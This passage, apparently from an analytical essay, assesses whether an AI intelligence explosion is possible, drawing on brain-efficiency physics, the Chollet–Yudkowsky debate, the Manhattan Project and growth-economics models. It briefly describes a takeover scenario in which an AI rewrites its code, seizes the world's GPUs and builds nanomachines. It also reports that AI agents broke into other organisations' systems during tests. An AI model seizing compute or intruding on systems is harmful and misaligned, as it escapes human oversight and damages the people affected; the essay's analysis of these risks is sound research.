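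The second part is wiring. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to copy the bit to the next. Brains and chips are mostly wiring, so this copying accounts for most of their energy use. He calculates that a brain needs about 1 watt for reliable signals.

The third part is the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Cannell thinks each synapse does something like multiplying two 8-bit numbers, using a current of ions instead of digital logic. It needs about 100,000 ions to represent a quantity that precisely despite random noise, so all the brain's synapses together would need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, so by his calculation the brain is within about a factor of ten of the minimum for its size.

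Cannell applies similar reasoning to graphics processors and concludes that they have only one or two orders of magnitude of improvement left. This is close to Epoch's factor of 200 and far below the 6.5 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues allow. The estimates differ because Cannell assumes the present kind of circuit, including its wires, while Davidson and colleagues consider any machine that erases ten bits per operation.

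In 2023 Cannell used this analysis against Yudkowsky's scenario of sudden foom, in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code on ordinary chips, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient within hours or days, and then builds microscopic machines to continue. Cannell considered this possible but unlikely. He also calculated that an AI controlling all the high-end GPUs that then existed, which he put at under a million, would get about 10²⁶ operations a day. If a human-level system took 10²⁶ operations to train and each further level took ten times more, the first step beyond human level would take over a week. This estimate assumes the 2023 supply of GPUs, and a larger supply would shorten the time.

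### Objections to Cannell's physics

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputed all three parts in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. A machine may need a lot of energy to hold a bit reliably, but it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, because only the Landauer minimum has to become heat. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers with as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell's ion current. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

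Cannell replied that engineers don't know how to build practical computers of this kind. Optical signals avoid the loss in wires, but light's wavelength is too long for the tiny connections on a chip, and superconducting wires need extreme cooling. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation", which was what he had meant. The concession matters because a future inventor, human or artificial, could overcome the limits of conventional computers by inventing an unconventional one, but could not overcome the second law.

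The dispute led to a small prize contest in 2023 for the best technical arguments about Cannell's essay. Ege Erdil, one of the winners, suggested checking the claim about wires against a real cable, and another contestant did the calculation for a 100-metre coaxial cable. A 1-watt signal loses 906 milliwatts to heat, but the cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, well below the 10 femtojoules Cannell had proposed as a lower bound.

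Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained why the tile picture fails. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. The wire's parts never hold separate bits, so it doesn't need to copy a bit from one nanometre to the next. The contest's organiser had earlier given a talk supporting Cannell's view. In the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he wrote that he had become much more sceptical and that the tile model seemed "likely invalid". He called himself a layman and asked for peer review, so his verdict is weaker evidence than the cable calculation, which anyone can check.

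The argument about synapses is harder to settle. If a brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 20 watts, each one uses as much energy as erasing 70 million bits at the Landauer limit. If an operation needs only ten erasures, as Davidson and colleagues assumed for chips, the brain uses about seven million times the minimum energy. If it needs 100,000 ions and the wiring Cannell describes, most of that gap disappears. Cannell argues that a synapse also stores and updates its own strength, which takes more precision than passing on a single pulse. One critic replied that this doesn't explain why a synapse should need so many molecules.

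The number of operations is itself uncertain. *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* compares four ways of estimating it but warns that none is robust, because neuroscientists understand too little about how the brain processes information. The physicist Jess Riedel nevertheless thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). He noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Wolpert leaned somewhat the other way, reasoning that brains use so much energy that evolution has presumably optimised them heavily to save it.

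These views are compatible if evolution has optimised the brain within constraints that engineers don't share. A brain has to grow from living cells, cool itself with blood and run on food. It may be about as good as an organ can be under those conditions but still be a poor guide to what an engineer could build.

### Supplying more power

Even if Cannell is right about efficiency, an inefficient machine can still outperform a brain if its owner gives it more electricity. A commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* imagined an AI that matched a human while using 1,000 times the power of a brain. That is about 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The commenter noted that this is well below the minimum wage and that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them.

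Cannell largely agreed. He added that energy efficiency matters more for robots, which have to carry their power supply, and that the total power available is still finite. He put the world's power production at under 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million such systems. But 250 million artificial researchers would be a far larger workforce than AI research has now, so this limit allows the kind of explosion that people worry about. He later said that energy was not an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI, but would be for a superintelligence more powerful than all of humanity.

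Another commenter asked why efficiency per operation should limit intelligence. Einstein's brain didn't use twice as much power as an average person's, so extra energy didn't make him a better physicist. Cannell's physical argument doesn't cover this, because it is about hardware. He also argued that evolution and AI researchers had independently found similar learning methods, which suggests that no vastly better one remains to be discovered. But he called this software argument "softer and less quantitative", and a software intelligence explosion depends on whether such a method exists.

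### How far software could improve

Davidson and colleagues set aside human obstacles such as regulation and estimated how far each source of progress could go before it reached an effective limit.

| Source of progress | Starting point | Assumed limit | Room in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10²⁹ operations to train a future GPT-6 | 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime of learning, then 4 to 12 orders better than that | 9 to 17, midpoint 13 |
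| Chip technology | 10¹³ operations per joule | 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule | About 6 |
| Chip production, energy on Earth | 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity | 100 times that share, and 3,000 times more energy from solar power | About 5 |
| Chip production, energy in space | All the solar power available on Earth | A billion times more, by capturing all the Sun's output | About 9 more |

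Software has the most room to improve before solar power in space is included, but its estimate is also the weakest. The figure for GPT-6 is extrapolated by assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would equal the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times more computation than a person to learn, which gives the first five orders of magnitude. Forethought's paper on the three feedback loops, by the same authors, gives a total of about 12 orders instead of 13, but this difference is much smaller than the uncertainty.

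The other 4 to 12 orders come from ways software might learn more efficiently than a brain. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Brains are also limited by biology, and people can share what they know only through language. Evolution produced the brain's learning methods by blind search. These points make it plausible that software could beat the brain, but they don't show by how much. Davidson has said that he asked people he interviewed to guess the size of each possible improvement, then had others review the results.

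A later estimate by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, is slightly lower, at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude counted from the point at which AI can fully automate AI research. The effective compute used in training had recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. They acknowledge "a fair amount of guesswork", and Davidson has accepted that the true uncertainty is wider than their range.

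James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts one of the supporting arguments, which he discusses with Davidson in the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). The argument uses the Chinchilla scaling rule, which DeepMind researchers derived from experiments on language models. For a given amount of training computation, the rule gives the best balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. By this standard, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it receives in a lifetime, and the ideal would be a brain the size of a honeybee's that learned for a million years.

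A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons, some 80,000 times fewer than a human's, and a million years is about 30,000 times longer than a human takes to grow up and train. The total computation is broadly similar, so the rule can treat a honeybee's brain trained for a million years as an alternative to a human's trained for the usual time. But the rule describes how well language models predict text over the range of sizes that researchers tested. Applying it to a honeybee's brain assumes that such a small network could hold what a human expert knows if it were trained for long enough, and no experiment supports that.

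Even with no allowance for beating the brain, Davidson and colleagues' method would leave five orders of magnitude of possible improvement. Davidson and Houlden report that Matthew Barnett and Erdil, who helped expose the flaw in Cannell's account of wires, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. That is well short of every physical limit in these estimates, so if Erdil and Barnett are right, something other than physics will stop the explosion.

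## "Intelligence is not magic": arguments from analogy and history

Physics allows for much more intelligence than the human brain has, so sceptics of an intelligence explosion need another reason to expect AI to stall. Many of them say that intelligence is not magic. The disputed version of this claim is that extra intelligence soon stops bringing extra power. The slogan can also mean that no mind escapes the laws of physics, which nobody disputes. Even Yudkowsky, who helped found the AI safety organisation MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), accepts in its *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that growth would end when a system ran out of atoms and usable energy.

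Beyond some level, more intelligence must add little to an agent's power. The sceptic's case depends on that level being not far above human intelligence, which no known law of physics implies. The evidence for it comes mostly from comparisons with gifted people, the history of science and the building of the atomic bomb.

### What "magic" means

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017, five years before effective accelerationism began. Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage, quoting each one.

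Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the world. Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He then defined a method as "magic" to an agent if the agent couldn't recognise it as a solution even after hearing it described, because it relies on regularities the agent doesn't know about. In his example, someone in 1517 who studied the design of an air conditioner couldn't have told that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure.

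Magic in this sense breaks no physical law, so the slogan doesn't refute it. The definition explains why nobody can list in advance what a much more intelligent system could do, but it doesn't show that many useful regularities remain undiscovered. Yudkowsky himself thought people might be running out of new physics to find, although he considered present technology far from the best that known physics allows.

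### Intelligence and its environment

Chollet starts from the claim that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone. In his view, intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment together, and it is always specialised. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while the rest of the line stays the same.

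He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including the vast majority in which the past is no guide to the future. He illustrated the point with coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works perfectly for one biased coin and badly for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a chance of heads of

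(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half before any flips, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It can learn the bias of any coin within a few hundred flips. A person is more general still, and would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. None of these methods beats guessing across all possible sequences, but some are more general than others in a world that contains patterns.

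Yudkowsky's argument is stronger. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence, people could not be more generally capable than octopuses in any sense, but the Moon landings show that they are.

Chollet is right that a system needs experience, since every system needs some information about its surroundings. Yudkowsky agreed but objected that this doesn't mean it needs a lot. An AI system might learn to control an octopus's body in three days instead of three decades. His evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that played the board game Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly with little computation, so the program had an ideal environment from the start.

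In *François Chollet*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked whether ability could explode within a particular category of tasks, and Chollet conceded that this was "probably possible to some extent". A software intelligence explosion needs rapid improvement in only one category, AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, argues that AI research resembles mathematics in that researchers can check results and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He may be too optimistic about checking results. A computer can verify a formal proof in minutes, but a new training method that works in a small trial may fail in a large one.

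### Clever people and chimpanzees

Chollet next argued that if the brain determined how well someone solves problems, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and would take over the world, but they don't. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Einstein became Einstein because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

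Yudkowsky replied that people differ too little for this comparison to show much. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average, and it couldn't have contained complicated machinery that other brains lack. If a new mental ability needed ten inherited parts, and half the population had each part, only about one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex abilities therefore spread through a whole species or don't develop, so people have nearly the same mental machinery, with slight differences in size. If every car in a race has almost the same engine, the drivers largely decide who wins, but a car with a hundred times the power would still be faster.

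The same reasoning, applied to chimpanzees, would wrongly imply that no human can reach the Moon, since even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone arguing against superhuman intelligence has to explain why their argument doesn't also rule out the gap between chimpanzees and people.

But brains alone did not produce that gap. Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, put the age of our species at about 200,000 years, and people spent nearly all of that time without writing, cities or rockets. Chollet pointed out that a gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Human brains made the Moon landing possible, but accumulating the knowledge and tools for it took far longer than a lifetime. On this reading, a superhuman AI might also need a long time to gain power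 that matches its intelligence.

Yudkowsky answered that a faster mind could work through the same series of opportunities more quickly. Each generation of people also has to learn everything again, while knowledge stored in software can be copied. This argument is convincing where the next step needs only thought and computation, but less so where it needs a new telescope or factory.

Barak, a computer scientist, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals have had great influence. But he added that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. AI companies would be running such populations, so the limits of a lone genius are a poor guide to what AI could do. The benefit would also depend on how well the population worked together. Yudkowsky cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands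 of players who coordinated online under four chess masters. He blamed the slowness of human speech, which AI systems may not share, but the game also suggests that a million copies of an AI may not achieve a million times as much as one.

### Science as a system that improves itself

Chollet's third argument was that recursive self-improvement is already common and doesn't explode. Science, for example, produces better computers and instruments, which help scientists discover more. Yet in his view science consumes exponentially growing resources while its output grows only linearly. He cited work by the scientist Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. If progress were exponential, the total significance of each decade's discoveries would have risen steeply. Chollet described that total as flat in physics, biology and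 medicine.

Chollet attributed this to "exponential friction". The first people in a field make the easy discoveries. Their successors have more to read before they can contribute, more colleagues to coordinate with and more expensive experiments to run. He compared science to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air resistance would still limit its speed, and without air, something else would. He added that he was questioning a popular story, not offering a mathematical proof.

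Yudkowsky objected that the world economy has grown exponentially, which would be impossible if every self-improving system hit a bottleneck it couldn't overcome. This refutes a universal law of linear progress, but it doesn't show that an explosion will happen, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes over twenty years to double. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but he blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", much as Andreessen blames a cautious culture for stagnation, and he didn't expect a single AI system to have the same problem. Barak, unlike Chollet, thought that science has been accelerating, because each advance helps to produce the next.

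Even if Chollet is right that scientific progress has been linear, linear progress can be extremely fast. Suppose each step forward takes twice as much research as the last, and the research workforce doubles every twenty years. Science then advances one step every twenty years. If AI made the workforce double every month, science would advance one step a month, which is still linear but 240 times as fast.

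AI research would also differ from human science because more efficient software would create more automated researchers. A discovery in physics may give physicists a better instrument, but it doesn't create more physicists. Some of Chollet's frictions would shrink too, since an AI system can read a field's literature much faster than a person. The cost of experiments is the friction most likely to remain.

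Yudkowsky accepts that experiments would be a bottleneck but denies that this would prevent an intelligence explosion. In a rough estimate, he imagined speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold while giving them only computers to experiment on. He guessed that progress might become only 50 times faster, or about a year's progress each week, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller, quicker experiments. In the opposite case, with ordinary researchers and processors a thousand times faster, he guessed that progress would be at most five times faster.

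### The Los Alamos example

In an October 2026 Korea Times column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda wrote that hopes and fears about AI both assume that "intelligence is all you need". Mukunda teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management and isn't part of the accelerationist movement. He argued that the United States tested this assumption when it gathered physicists such as Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and Robert Oppenheimer at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. Their laboratory accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost.

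Mukunda took the figure from *The price of the Manhattan Project* by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), which lists spending up to the end of 1945.

| Part of the project | Cost in millions of 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 74 | 4% |
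| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

The 4% figure understates the role of science because the project also paid for other research. The two research lines together come to about 8%, so most of the money still went to industry.

The example is good evidence that design and production were complements, meaning that a surplus of one couldn't make up for a lack of the other. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone. According to Wellerstein, German scientists were not far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to a bomb because it never came close to an industrial programme. Production was Germany's weak link, which is what economists call an essential task that is hard to improve.

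The budget shares are a poor measure of how much the scientists mattered, because a small expense can be essential to a project. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the American effort achieved little for several years, until encouraging British calculations persuaded the government to scale it up. A small amount of thinking thus redirected a great deal of industry. Intelligence could also replace some of the scarce material, though not all of it, through better designs. Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium from one bomb into several of a more economical type, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he didn't want a delay.

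The example says even less about speed, because a budget records what things cost and not how long they took. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020) dates the start of construction on Hanford's first large reactor to October 1943. Workers loaded its fuel eleven months later, and the first plutonium left for Los Alamos in February 1945. The National Park Service gives an earlier starting date, in June 1943, which makes the wait for fuel about fifteen months. It adds that the builders had neither precise blueprints nor a firm understanding of the physics involved. The whole project grew from little more than plans on paper in late 1942 to 125,310 employees 22 months later, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*

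Mukunda is right that intelligence can't build a power grid or a supply chain overnight. But the Manhattan Project built a new industry in about three years with 1940s technology. An AI company couldn't count on the project's wartime powers, or on a budget five times the original estimate. Money may be less of an obstacle now, though. Mukunda reports that four technology companies expect to invest roughly $760 billion this year, which is more than ten times the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost.

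The comparison also fits the chip production loop much better than the software loop, because chip production needs factories, just as the physicists needed Oak Ridge and Hanford.

Mukunda's more general argument is that intelligence needs fast, clear feedback, which mathematics and coding provide and cancer research doesn't. The writer Kevin Kelly calls the neglect of this point "thinkism". Mukunda contrasts the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and succeeded. They needed experiments, as Mukunda says, but they also found a much cheaper kind than building a full-sized aircraft for each wing. A very capable AI researcher might also find cheaper experiments.

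### What an analogy can establish

A single historical case can refute a general claim. The Manhattan Project refutes the claim that intelligence is sufficient by itself, and the gap between chimpanzees and people refutes the claim that differences in intelligence never produce large differences in power. But to predict from either case how fast AI will improve, one would need to know that the same mechanism is at work in AI development and that its delays are of similar length.

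Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet shows how an argument from analogy can go wrong. Chollet listed personal investing and military empires among the systems that feed on their own growth without exploding. Yudkowsky pointed out that the neutrons in a nuclear weapon also form a feedback loop, which finishes before a person could react. Investing and fission have the same abstract structure, so the structure alone doesn't determine whether a doubling takes ten years or a tiny fraction of a second.

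He named two related mistakes. "Precedented, therefore harmless" is arguing that a supernova is safe because societies already manage hydrogen bombs, and "Bounded, therefore harmless" is arguing that it is safe because its temperature is finite. These are useful warnings to accelerationists, but the supernova is also an analogy, and it shows that a bounded process can be deadly without showing that AI will be.

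### From "no explosion" to "no danger"

Doubt about a fast takeoff can support a near-zero estimate of existential risk from AI only if an intelligence explosion is the only way AI could cause such a catastrophe. Some people still treat the case against an explosion as a reason not to worry. Verdon has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

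Several people who doubt parts of the explosion story reject that premise. Boaz Barak disliked the alarmists' talk of "intelligence" and "consciousness", but he agreed with them about deploying technology that nobody can fully predict, and thought there was a real chance that some technology would eventually destroy humanity. Nielsen (2024), whose work Chollet used as evidence that science isn't exploding, argues that deeper understanding keeps giving people more power to damage the world. His examples include genetic engineering, nanotechnology and superintelligent AI. Other sceptics focus on less extreme harms with better evidence behind them, such as the bias, lack of transparency and distorted labour markets listed by the philosopher David Thorstad.

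Smith made the argument most directly in November 2026. He has grown sceptical that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to debate, partly because ordinary progress may be just as dangerous. He points out that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every human mathematician, and nobody counts this as an explosion. At the present steady rate, he expects AI to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years. Systems can also do harm without being superhuman. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

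Simple arithmetic supports Smith. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that the length of software task that leading AI systems can complete has recently doubled every three to four months. Under the plain exponential growth that Verdon predicted, without acceleration, a constant doubling time of four months would increase that length 64-fold in two years.

But Smith goes too far when he says an explosion might be hard to distinguish from rapid ordinary progress. The same gain in ability is easier to handle over three years than over three months.

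Smith's other argument is that if an explosion is possible, little can be done about it. Halving the pace of AI progress would only delay the explosion from, for example, 2032 to 2037, or 2028 to 2030. Once it began, AI progress would far outpace safety research. But safety research done before the explosion would still help, and five more years is a long time for a young field. Smith also assumes that a slowdown would affect only the period before the explosion. If a chip shortage or a legal limit on chip use continued after the explosion began, the explosion itself would be slower.

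The philosopher Dan Williams tries to define what a sceptic can reasonably claim. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. In his account, a responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but questions whether the change will be as fast and as large as believers expect.

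Williams is broadly sympathetic to this scepticism, partly because extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. But he admits that the believers' forecasts have often been better than their critics'. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. He knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective, and concludes that when societies decide what to do, sceptics must allow for the possibility that they are wrong. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance still has good reason to prepare for it, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

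By Williams's standard, Chollet's essay is only partly responsible scepticism. His argument that bottlenecks will slow self-improvement is about speed, and it remains unsettled. But he also wrote that future AI systems would be no more able than individual people to develop an AI greater than themselves. That claim is about direction, and neither the limits of clever people nor the slow progress of science is enough to support it.

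## Economic models of bottlenecks and self-improvement

Chollet's claim that bottlenecks will slow self-improvement depends on quantities such as how much harder each discovery is than the last and how well extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Growth economists have equations for these quantities, most of which they developed to explain ordinary economies. Few of the people applying these equations to AI have any connection with the accelerationist movement.

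### The research equation

The usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. If the exponent λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δR^λ A^(−β), so if the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as technology advances.

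AI changes this because it can enlarge its own workforce. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and A is the efficiency of its software, R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β, called r or the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, which makes progress exponential, and falls if r is below 1.

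Suppose λ = 1, so that β = 1/r, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r). At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and at r = 0.8 it takes 1.19 times as long.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months at r = 1.2 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.7 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
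| Third | 9.5 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| Fourth | 8.5 | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 7.6 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Tenth | 4.2 | 12.0 | 57.1 |
| First ten together | 75 | 120 | 295 |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 110 months, so the equation gives infinite efficiency after about nine years, whereas at r = 0.8 efficiency always stays finite. But the three cases look similar at the start. The first three doublings take 32 months at r = 1.2 and 43 months at r = 0.8, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data.

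The length of the first doubling can also matter more than r. If it took one month instead of twelve, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in just over two years at r = 0.8, even though progress would be slowing from the start. More duplication makes the acceleration gentler. With λ at 0.5 and r still at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last.

### Complements and the ceiling on research speed

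The research equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research combines thinking with experiments. Economists describe such combinations with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

Q = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Q is research output, L is research labour, human or artificial, and K is experimental compute, the computing power available for testing ideas. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At σ = 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

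Suppose an AI company gets unlimited research labour but no more experimental compute. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. This leaves only the compute term, and output approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its original level. The ceiling is twice the original output at σ = 0.5 and 32 times at σ = 5/6 (about 0.83).

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
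|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 5/6 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |

The claim that a million automated researchers would be stuck waiting for chips holds in every row of this table, but in the last row they still do two years' work in a month. A real bottleneck can therefore still permit a very large acceleration, and even the twofold ceiling would bring two years' progress each year.

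A ceiling on research output stops the acceleration from compounding. Once output reaches the ceiling, further software gains add almost nothing to research effort, and growth slows again as new ideas get harder to find. To get past it, the company has to buy more chips or find experiments that need less computing power. The ceiling is proportional to the experimental compute, K, so doubling K doubles the ceiling.

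The ceiling also depends on the weight w of the scarce input, and equals (1/w)^(σ/(1−σ)). With σ at 0.5 and a tenth of the weight on the scarce input, research can speed up at most tenfold, compared with twofold with equal weights. Existing estimates of σ in AI research cover nearly the whole range that matters.

### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti apply the same mathematics to the whole economy. They call their model one of "weak links", meaning that σ is below 1. If software has a weight of 2% in the economy and σ is 0.5, an infinite supply of free software would raise output by only about 2%.

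The economist William Baumol described a related effect called cost disease, in which services whose productivity barely improves, such as live music, become steadily more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If σ is 0.5 and the cost of one of two equally important tasks falls a hundredfold, people use ten times as much of it relative to the other, yet its share of total spending falls from 50% to 9%. The task that didn't improve then accounts for 91% of spending, and its productivity determines most of the economy's further growth.

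Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in 2017. Tadepalli explains that this is why they emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth. If people must still do some essential tasks, rapid progress on all the others can't keep total growth accelerating.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He also points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. He argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated, so the large gains will come late. In the journal version of the essay, he still calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed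 up economic growth, which has been about 2% a year in the United States for 150 years.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measured how much automation contributed to past American growth. On individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At that pace, a machine's advantage on a given task doubles about every 23 years. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. About half of past growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the two economists' Princeton talk.

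Jones and Tonetti mostly forecast slow growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a figure of 4% higher output by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. He thinks weak links largely explain why economists and AI researchers expect such different futures. But Jones and Tonetti also consider a scenario in which every task improves as fast as computer chips have. Growth in that scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. An economy growing at 13% a year doubles in under six years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

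These forecasts cover the whole economy, but a weak link in medicine, such as a slow drug trial, doesn't slow an AI company's research. The argument applies to an intelligence explosion only if AI research has weak links of its own, and Jones and Tonetti's national figures can't show whether it does.

Jones warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward, because someone can do great damage by breaking a single link. For example, an AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering could help an attacker hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Accelerationists who rely on weak links to argue that takeoff will be gradual also have to accept that weak links don't make AI safer.

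### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

David Thorstad, who is not an accelerationist, uses some of the same economics to argue against the strong claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker economic versions of the claim, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration, and refers readers to the economist William Nordhaus for them.

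Thorstad (2022) begins *Against the singularity hypothesis* by demanding extraordinary evidence, as Williams also does. Many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then level off. A 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

Like Chollet, he argues that the easy discoveries are made first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only a huge increase in staff and money sustained Moore's law. AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

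Thorstad is right that ideas became much harder to find, but the same figures can support the opposite conclusion. If research productivity fell eighteen-fold while progress stayed steady, research effort must have risen eighteen-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. Transistor counts doubled roughly 21 times over those 43 years. Each doubling of research therefore produced about five doublings of transistor counts, which matches Forethought's estimate for hardware and implies an r far above 1. Returns that high would have been enough for progress to accelerate if chips had been doing the research. This ratio doesn't apply to software, and it leaves out the growing cost of factories.

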